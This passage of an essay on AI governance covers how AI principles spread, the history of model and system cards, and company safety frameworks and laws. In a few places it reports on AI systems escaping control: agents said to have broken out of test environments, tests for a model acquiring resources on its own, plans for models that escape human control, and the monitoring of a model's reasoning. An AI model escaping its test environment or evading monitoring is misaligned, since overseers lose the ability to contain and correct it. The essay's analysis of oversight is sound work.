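No prominent study seems to have tested DiMaggio and Powell's predictions on the companies that build the most advanced models. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* applies a different theory, in which people gradually come to accept departures from a safety standard because nothing has gone wrong so far. On this account, each model that a company releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one. Rival laboratories could therefore come to accept similar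 risks without copying one another, because they face the same commercial pressure and have each released models without a catastrophe.

### Telling imitation from independent discovery

AI developers might have converged on transparency and safety testing because these are good ideas, just as surgeons everywhere wash their hands before operating because it prevents infections. That would explain the developers' agreement without a theory of legitimacy. Some organisation theorists raise a related objection to institutional theory, that organisations which depend on the same suppliers and governments will make similar choices out of self-interest. They think the theory is most useful where a practice spreads to organisations whose circumstances differ.

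Timing is the easiest evidence to check when separating imitation from independent discovery. A company that developed its principles independently should have done so after encountering a problem itself, while one that copied should have followed a prominent example. The rush of AI principles after 2016 fits imitation, but machine learning was also improving quickly and newspapers were reporting its failures, so many organisations had the same reason to write principles at the same time. Google's statement followed a dispute among its own staff, which suggests that it was at least partly a response to a real problem. To settle the question for other companies, a historian would need to know when each began drafting and what it had read.

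Shared wording is stronger evidence of copying when the words are unusual. If organisations had chosen their themes independently, at the rates in the 2019 survey, two documents picked at random would both mention transparency about 76 per cent of the time ((73/84)²) and both mention dignity about 2 per cent of the time ((13/84)²). A shared interest in transparency is therefore almost no evidence of copying, while a shared interest in dignity suggests some connection. A shared phrase is stronger evidence still, such as Meta's echo of Anthropic's three aims in its instructions for Llama. This test can't be used on the Dumfries House Principles, because the companies endorsed a single text.

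Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared successes, because people who reason well should reach the same right answer, but there are many ways to be wrong. A possible example in AI is Chalkidis's finding that companies rarely explain which of their aims comes first when two conflict. But each company has its own reason to leave this out, because critics could hold a published ranking against it. The omission would be stronger evidence of copying if it served nobody's interests.

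The last test is whether organisations adopt a practice without having the problem it solves. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker used this test in a 1983 study of American cities that reformed how they hired officials. Where state law left the choice to cities, circumstances such as the size of a city's immigrant population helped to predict which ones reformed early. Later, these circumstances no longer predicted adoption, which suggests that cities first reformed for practical reasons and afterwards because reform had come to be expected of a legitimate city.

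Nobody has published a similar analysis of AI principles. The 2019 list includes Deutsche Telekom, the accounting-software company Sage and the Finnish bank OP, none of which was a leading developer of AI. This looks like imitation, though a bank that uses software to decide who gets a loan also has its own reason to worry about fairness. A better test would compare each organisation's principles with its use of AI, to see whether companies with little at stake adopted them as readily as those with a lot.

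### Cheap to keep, awkward to lack

Organisations adopted AI principles before anyone had compared companies that had them with companies that didn't. A company can easily change its principles, as Google showed. Having none is probably harder, since a company whose rivals have all signed a set of principles may have to explain why it hasn't. The pressure to sign grows with each new signatory, which gives principles a weak form of increasing returns even if they do no good.

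By 2019, some of the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues surveyed had proposed outside audits, a stronger option than general principles. Audits may not have been feasible then, because auditors need a standard to check against and few existed for AI, so it would be harsh to call the choice of general principles an avoidable error. Principles may also have helped by giving ethics staff something to cite in an argument, though the interviews suggest that citing a coming law worked better.

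Companies later added more specific commitments while keeping their old statements of principles. They now have safety frameworks, which, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), are similar in many ways but define levels of risk differently. They also publish documents about individual models, which at least contain claims that an outsider can try to check. Ahlawat's interviewees had found documentation one of the easier practices to make routine.

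## Model cards and system cards

A model card is a short, structured summary of a model's intended use, performance and limits. A system card is a longer report on tests, risks and safeguards, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish with a major release. Both grew out of a proposal by researchers, most of them at Google, who were concerned about software that worked well for some people and badly for others.

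### Errors that an average hides

As a graduate student at MIT, Joy Buolamwini found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Any documentation supplied with models at the time included very little information about which groups of people they worked well for.

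A single accuracy figure can hide this problem. Suppose a developer tests a face detector on 900 photos of lighter-skinned people and 100 of darker-skinned people. If it misses 9 lighter-skinned faces and 30 darker-skinned ones, its overall miss rate is 3.9 per cent, but the rate is 1 per cent for lighter-skinned people and 30 per cent for darker-skinned people.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that developers attach a one- or two-page document to every released model, with results broken down by group. It noted that US regulators had required drug trials to report results this way since 1998. The paper suggested nine sections for the document and filled them in for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

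| Section | What it should contain | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence | Google and the University of Toronto, 2018; a neural network |
| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and unsuitable uses | Adding cartoon smiles to photos; not for judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect results | Age and gender tested; skin type, camera and lighting relevant but not tested |
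| Metrics | Measures of performance, and why they were chosen | Four error rates |
| Evaluation data | What the developer tested on, and why | Part of a public collection of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same details, or at least the mix of groups if the data is secret | Another part of that collection |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates by age, by gender and by both |
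| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken to reduce them | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps and further tests | No data on race or skin type |

The card needs several error rates because a model can do well on one and badly on another:

false negative rate = smiles missed / all real smiles

false discovery rate = wrong "smile" verdicts / all "smile" verdicts

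Suppose 20 of 100 older men are smiling, and the model labels 25 of them as smiling, 18 correctly. It misses 2 of the 20 smiles, a false negative rate of 10 per cent, but 7 of its 25 "smile" labels are wrong, a false discovery rate of 28 per cent. The real detector's false discovery rate was also much higher for older men than for other groups, although it missed more smiles among men as a whole.

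Combinations of factors, such as race and sex, matter for the same reason. Mitchell and colleagues cited a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The company defended itself by showing that it hired both women and Black people, but the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged the main weakness of their proposal, which is that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended using them alongside other checks, such as outside audits.

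### A file attached to every model

Hugging Face made the proposal routine by using the card as the "read me" file in each model's folder. It also published guidelines on what to include, and Mitchell joined the company in 2021. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site held 74,970 models in October 2022, of which 32,111, or about 43 per cent, had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads.

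Most of the cards were incomplete. The researchers used keywords to find out which sections developers had filled in.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly recorded what they already knew, such as training settings, and left out what would have taken extra work or made the model look worse. Software had written about 85 per cent of the environmental sections. Evaluation sections tended to give one overall score, so even completed cards often lacked the breakdown by group that the format was designed to provide. Disclaimers, such as warnings not to use the model for medical diagnosis, are useful but also protect the developer, and they appeared in 89 per cent of the limitations sections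 for the top 100 models.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a detailed card increases a model's downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of the 16 models in one batch rose by 29 per cent, while similar models without new cards showed no significant change. For the other 26, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for the models without new cards. The researchers suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday had hidden the effect in the larger batch. But they had uploaded the two batches only a week apart, so the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads. The evidence that cards increase downloads is therefore weak, and popular models may have cards because their developers are more careful.

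*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) suggests that cards have improved unevenly. Of the 100 Hugging Face cards it examined, over 90 per cent covered the model's design, evaluation and computing needs, but only about 20 per cent discussed how to interpret the model's workings. Its sample was smaller and its method different, so these figures don't measure a trend.

### From a card to a release report

OpenAI published short model cards for GPT-2 and GPT-3. In April 2022 it published a longer document, which it called a system card, for the image generator DALL·E 2. The new name fit because the document also covered the filters and access rules around the model. The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 was 60 pages long and described tests by more than 50 outside experts, who checked whether the model would help with dangerous chemicals and whether it showed signs of being able to acquire resources on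 its own.

OpenAI also left out much of the information listed in the 2019 template. Its technical report on GPT-4 gave readers far more information about what the model might do than about how OpenAI had made it. OpenAI withheld the model's size, its hardware and the contents of its training data, citing competition and safety.

By 2025, system cards largely reported on whether a model had become dangerous. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* stated that neither model reached the company's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos, which the blogger thezvi discussed at length in *Claude Mythos* (2026), shows how much the contents of these cards have changed.

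| | 2019 template | Claude Mythos system card |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Typically a model with one task | A general model that Anthropic had withheld from the public |
| Main concern | More errors for some groups of people | Cyberattacks, and careless or deceptive behaviour by the model |
| Main evidence | Error rates for each group | Tests of hacking, general ability, refusals and alignment |
| Length | One or two pages | At least seven numbered sections and an appendix |

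The change made sense because a general model has no single intended use. The developer of a smile detector can count its mistakes, but a general model's error rates by age and gender wouldn't show whether it could help someone break into a hospital's computers. Those error rates still matter when such a model screens job applicants, though the company that builds the screening tool may be better placed to measure them.

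### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

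Part of this fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers rewrote the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. They also added companies that had never taken part, and collected information themselves for six companies that didn't submit a report. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report, still treated the 2025 edition as the latest in October 2026.

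The index also helps show what system cards lack. Companies commonly published tests of abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap can make a model look better than it is.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Anthropic met almost every disclosure indicator that OpenAI met, and some that OpenAI did not. Institutional isomorphism would produce this sort of clustering, but so would similar products and similar legal advice.

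### Two missing cards

In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without a model card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* contrasted Google with Anthropic, OpenAI "and even Meta". Nolan and Kahn (2025) explained in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had made relevant pledges at the White House in 2023, under a G7 code the same year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The White House pledge covered every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art.

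Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". It published a six-page card on 16 April, three weeks after the model. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said a detailed report would be published once per model family, after the finished versions came out. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called the card "meager". He thought Google had either released the model before finishing its safety tests or decided to hold back results while it called the model a preview. Google denied that it had broken its commitments.

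The longer report came in late June, but the dispute continued. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, which would have ended the argument about previews. Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test the model.

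OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google's card appeared, and did not plan to publish a system card for it. A spokesperson told reporters that it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many tests, but OpenAI also advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o. Safety tests of GPT-4o had found some risks below the company's limits, and outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 exceeded those limits. OpenAI later added that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities or ways of interacting with a model, as *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported.

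Google claimed to be meeting its obligation and OpenAI claimed an exemption, but neither argued that system cards were unnecessary. Organisations tend to respond this way when they accept that a norm exists. The criticism may also have had some effect. In May 2025 OpenAI opened a web page of safety test results that it updates between releases. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now lists separate, dated cards for many versions of Gemini, including small ones, although Bankston had feared that variants would go undocumented. OpenAI's later practice fits the exemption it claimed, since its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers a new way of interacting, with voice models that can listen and speak at the same time.

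The norm is much weaker in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released up to September 2026. The Indian Express reported in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* that the firm found published safety results for 31 models, only nine of them available by launch. The developers may have run tests privately, and the report gave no comparable American figure. Still, these companies build similar models with similar methods, so the technology itself doesn't make safety reports inevitable. Public pledges, journalists and local law probably explain more of the difference.

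### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made part of the practice mandatory. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a transparency report by the time they make such a model available to others. The report must give the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Each violation can cost these larger developers up to $1 million.

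The statute lets developers put this information in a system card or model card, so legislators largely adopted what companies were already doing. Had it been in force, it would also have changed the arguments of 2025, because a preview that the public can use appears to count as a deployment, and a computing threshold replaces the company's own judgment about which models are frontier models. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the statute would have covered GPT-4.1, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computing power it used.

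The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form for this purpose. The form covers the model's design and size, the sources of its training data, and the computing power and energy used. Developers give some of this information to companies that build on the model and the rest to regulators on request. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training data. Developers are therefore documenng much of what OpenAI dropped from its public reports in 2023, but few people will see it.

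### What readers now need

A card describes a model at release, but companies keep changing the instructions, tools and filters around it. Mitchell and colleagues wanted a new card with each version, and their second example showed how much results can change between versions. An early version of a program that scored comments for toxicity did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better. A web page of current results, like OpenAI's, suits frequent changes better than a long report if the company keeps the old figures for comparison.

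Publishing cards only at release also leaves out models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos while limiting access to selected organisations, but companies don't have to tell the public about models they keep to themselves. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

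Comparing models by their cards has proved harder than the format's inventors hoped. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, tried to compare four companies' new models and found that laboratories often ran different tests, or the same test with different tools and settings. They condensed the results into small Pokémon-style cards, which are easier to read but don't make results from different tests comparable.

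Other proposals would change how developers write the documents. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) favours prompting developers to fill in sections as they work, while the details are fresh. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) would build the card around EU requirements so an inspector could certify the model. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) would reorganise the ethics section around risk management. It also repeats a concern that cards serve engineers and regulators better than the people a model affects.

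Readers of a model card or system card still have to trust its author. Discussing Anthropic's claims about Mythos, thezvi wrote, "Yes, I am taking Anthropic's word for all of this." His reasons included public demonstrations and the cooperation of large technology firms that would have noticed a bluff. A less prominent model wouldn't attract that scrutiny. Outside evaluators can help if they have enough access and can publish what they find without the company's approval.

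The original format still works well for software with a single job. In April, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) complained in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that companies selling tools to detect images of child abuse published almost nothing about how often the tools failed. In November, OpenAI released such a classifier with a card that included evaluation details. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that people in the field finally had the information they needed to use such a system effectively. Mitchell co-wrote both articles.

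### How the card became standard

Developers adopted the model card before anyone had tested whether it led readers to better decisions than rival formats did. By 2018 those rivals included "nutrition labels" for datasets and IBM's FactSheets. Hugging Face then built the model card into its website. Developers now use the word "card" even for a 60-page risk report, which is good evidence that they copied the name from earlier practice.

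Until 2026, a company that released a model without a card faced little more than criticism. Cards could have had increasing returns, because each comparable card makes the others more useful, but laboratories' tests differ too much for readers to benefit much. The law now penalizes the largest developers if they publish nothing. It specifies what information they must publish but not the layout, so a company can still replace the card with something better.

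Outside audits were a known alternative to companies' own accounts from the beginning. They were feasible for simple products, as Buolamwini's study of face recognition showed. For such products, relying on companies' accounts for so long looks partly avoidable. That reliance is harder to fault for the largest models, because few organisations could test them before 2023 and only the developer could grant early access.

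Large developers dropped the 2019 model card template within about four years, once they had models whose dangers it didn't cover. The system cards that replaced it depend on the companies' safety frameworks. A company can report in a system card that a model is below the "High" threshold only because its framework already defines "High".

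## Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. AI companies have published at least a dozen, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines the company's "High" threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Within about two years, California and the European Union had written the same design into their rules for large developers, although nobody had shown how much it lowers the risk of a catastrophe.

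### How a framework works

The evaluation organisation METR introduced the design in 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals. A developer first names something a future model might do that could cause a disaster, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It sets a threshold for how much help would be too much, and tests its models periodically to see whether they have reached it. If one has, the developer must add safeguards before going further. These usually include limits on what users can get from the model. They also usually include better protection for its weights, the numbers it learned in training, since a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters.

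METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a typical threshold from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Developers can test for this with an uplift trial, which compares how well novices do on a relevant task with and without the model. If novices score 20 per cent without the model, a score of 22 per cent with it would be reassuring and 70 per cent would be alarming, but the developer still has to decide which scores in between count as significant help.

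The design appealed to people who disagreed about how soon such models would arrive, because they could still agree on what a company should do if it built one. It also had a precedent in biology, where laboratories must use stricter containment for more dangerous germs. Anthropic called its tiers AI Safety Levels.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a more ambitious proposal from about the same time, considered how all the leading developers could pause together if one of them discovered a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A company could adopt METR's design alone, whereas a joint pause required rivals to cooperate. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories from working together on safety even when the benefits are clear. METR's design was therefore easier to adopt, whether or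 not it controlled risk better.

### From Anthropic to Seoul

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which came out after the summit.

The signatories had agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month. They might have written frameworks anyway, but the timing suggests that most companies were responding to their promise to governments rather than to new evidence that frameworks work.

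Signatories kept the promise to different degrees. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of these frameworks, names six signatories that had not published one by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Three of the six are Chinese, which fits with safety reporting being less common in China. But G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both based in Abu Dhabi, and only G42 published a framework, so national custom can't be the whole explanation.

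METR, which introduced the format, also offers two example drafts, one of them for companies whose models are not yet among the most advanced. It calls them "illustrative only" and invites laboratories to ask for help. Outsiders can't tell which companies used the drafts.

Some of the published details look borrowed. Microsoft grades risk as low, medium, high or critical, the same four levels as in OpenAI's original framework. But even this match is weak evidence of copying, because security engineers already used those words to grade software flaws.

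### Similar headings, different promises

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for models in use | 12 |
| Accountability, through internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
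| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine elements that METR tracks. Amazon's lacks only the conditions for halting development, and Cohere's has only four elements. Two of the three elements found in every framework, oversight and updates, are also among the easiest to promise, since METR counts an intention to set up oversight as accountability. Promises that could delay a product are less common. Three companies' frameworks have no capability thresholds, which were the core of the original design.

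The companies agree more closely on which risks to address. According to METR's list, eleven of the twelve frameworks cover chemical or biological weapons and eleven cover cyberattacks. Six cover AI that automates AI research, and only two cover large-scale manipulation.

Companies' thresholds can be hard to compare even when they name the same risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out the cyber thresholds of three companies.

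| Framework | What a model must do to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable security flaws |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and exploit them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
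| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | No threshold |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described a worrying level of cyber ability but left the exact threshold and safeguards to be decided later. Version 3.0 dropped the category without defining either, though Anthropic continued to test for cyber ability.

OpenAI's "High" threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold refer to roughly the same harm, but OpenAI considers what a model can do, while Google DeepMind considers what would happen as a result. A model that can automate attacks but is available only to a few trusted security firms would reach OpenAI's threshold and might not reach Google DeepMind's. If only one company's model has reached its threshold, outsiders can therefore infer very little about which model is more dangerous.

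Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on expected harm:

expected harm per year = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per successful attack

As a hypothetical example, suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year, 2 per cent succeed and each success costs $1 million, for an expected harm of $20 million a year. If a public model raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected harm rises by $25 million to $45 million. If restricting access cut that increase to a fifth, it would be $5 million. A shared limit of $10 million on added harm would then allow the restricted release but require more safeguards for the public one.

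The calculation is simple, but most of its inputs are guesses. Anterola and colleagues chose their own illustrative values for cyberattacks, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too weak to support any number. They had more success with automated AI research, where they could set a limit based on the speed of AI progress that covered all three companies' wording. Common thresholds were therefore a realistic option for some risks by mid-2026, but not for all.

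### The comparison with older industries

Engineers in older industries often begin with the amount of risk they will accept. Airliner designers, for instance, aim to keep catastrophic failures of a system below about one per billion flight hours, and work backwards from that figure to the parts and backups they need. AI companies have mostly started from a capability and called the resulting risk "severe" or "acceptable" without a number.

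*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria and explained every score. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

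They also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion. If one company scored 60 on audits and 0 on testing, and another scored 0 and 60, each would average 30 across the two criteria, but the peer ceiling would average 60.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
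| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low scores should be read with some caution. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, also led the work that supplied their criteria, and a different group might have chosen a more lenient standard. The team scored companies' documents rather than their practices, so a company with good practices but a short document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

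Falling short of the peer ceiling is harder to excuse, because at least one competitor had already adopted each of the practices behind it. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could learn the most from banks and other regulated businesses. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audits. Although METR had found accountability in all twelve frameworks, companies often lacked people whose job was to enforce it.

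Companies also shared three large gaps, probably for different reasons. Most had almost no process for finding risks that nobody had named. This may be a weakness of METR's design, which starts with a list of known dangers. None did well at stating how much risk it would tolerate, perhaps because publishing a figure for acceptable deaths would bring very bad press. Plans for a model that escapes human control were also thin, mainly because nobody knew what would work.

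Events in 2026 made that last gap more worrying. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a news summary by the law firm Fladgate, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that AI agents had broken out of test environments. Google DeepMind's framework already listed misalignment as a risk, but that had not been enough to prevent such failures.

The best defence of the frameworks is that companies needed a first draft. Aviation and nuclear power improved their rules after accidents, but AI developers may not get a chance to learn from an accident that kills millions of people. A framework at least makes a company decide in advance what would worry it, and gives critics a text to improve. Companies do revise their frameworks. By November 2026, METR listed version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the ninth version in just over three years. However, Stelling and colleagues found that some companies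 had weakened commitments without clear justification.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The EU's Code of Practice is more specific. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

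Other governments are moving in the same direction. OpenAI's policy statement *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a common baseline. In November 2026 Australia announced plans to require companies with the most advanced models to maintain and publish frameworks, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

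These rules make it harder for a company to abandon its framework, but they may also encourage weaker promises. If a company can be fined for breaking its own policy, its lawyers have a good reason to replace "will" with "may". Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks already used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including pauses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that governments can entrench ineffective measures by acting too early. SB 53 reduces this danger by letting each company set its own thresholds, but companies can then set them too high.

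### Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's Critical level

Anthropic had promised to stop developing more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough, but version 3.0 of its policy removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's reason was that safety is "a collective action problem", since the total risk depends on what several developers do. Suppose, for example, that three companies are racing, and any company that pauses loses 5 units of business. Each pause also lowers the risk of a catastrophe, and that reduction is worth 2 units to every company. A company that pauses alone gains 2 and loses 5. If all three pause, each gains 6 and loses 5, so all are slightly better off than if none had. But each would do better still by continuing while the other two paused, because it would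 gain 4 and lose nothing.

This is a serious argument against relying on one company's promise. It also means that the new pause condition is weakest in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts weaker triggers, its rivals face pressure to match them. Stelling and colleagues worried similarly about companies that judge risk relative to their competitors, because all of them could lower their standards together without any of them appearing reckless. Anthropic may have been right that its old pledge was unrealistic, but other companies now have less reason to make a similar one.

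OpenAI's framework had more visible effects that year. It requires safeguards before release for models at the "High" level, and also during development for models at the "Critical" level, even those OpenAI never plans to release. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal Astra work that didn't meet its stricter controls. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model at that level. It began releasing Astra two days later but limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

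Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, adds that OpenAI monitored everything Astra did, including its written reasoning, and required it to pass an alignment test before wider use inside the company. The framework therefore affected how OpenAI handled the model, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. Neither Google DeepMind's framework nor version 3.0 of Anthropic's had a matching cyber level, so outsiders could not easily tell whether another company's model needed the same precautions.

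### The planned standards body

If competition keeps a company from being strict alone, one remedy is a common standard. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the 2023 announcement of the companies' industry group, listed support for best practices and standards among the group's aims. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a US body with more authority than the forum. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the securities industry funds and a federal agency oversees.

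Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis hoped to have it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

The heads of the three leading companies disagreed on how much power to give governments. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, while OpenAI's Sam Altman preferred a US-led international forum. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA that July.

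The government's effort then stalled, and the companies went ahead without it. In his September statement, Lehane wrote that OpenAI would work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support". On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). These statements confirm the plan, but most of the details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. None of them appears to have announced a launch by early December.

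*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 on a Chinese financial news site, gives a fuller account of that report. It says the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and approve independent auditors. It would also work out how laboratories should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, which could give the frameworks some of the precision they lack. The planners had not decided whether the body would test models itself. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, so people with a long history in this field might also help write the common standard.

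The plan has drawn objections from competitors and regulators. Cohere's chief executive called the large laboratories a "cartel", according to The Straits Times. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers could coordinate on safety, but Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to Fladgate. A safety test that only rich companies can afford could keep smaller rivals out of the market. However, suspicion of coordination also makes it harder for companies to solve the collective problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause.

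Governments are filling some of the gaps. The White House deadlines for outside evaluators and internal controls apply to six companies, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere were among ten companies that backed a "Paris call" for common technical standards, but Google and Meta did not sign it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Mistral had also signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework when METR compiled its list a year and a half later.

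### Whether better frameworks were possible

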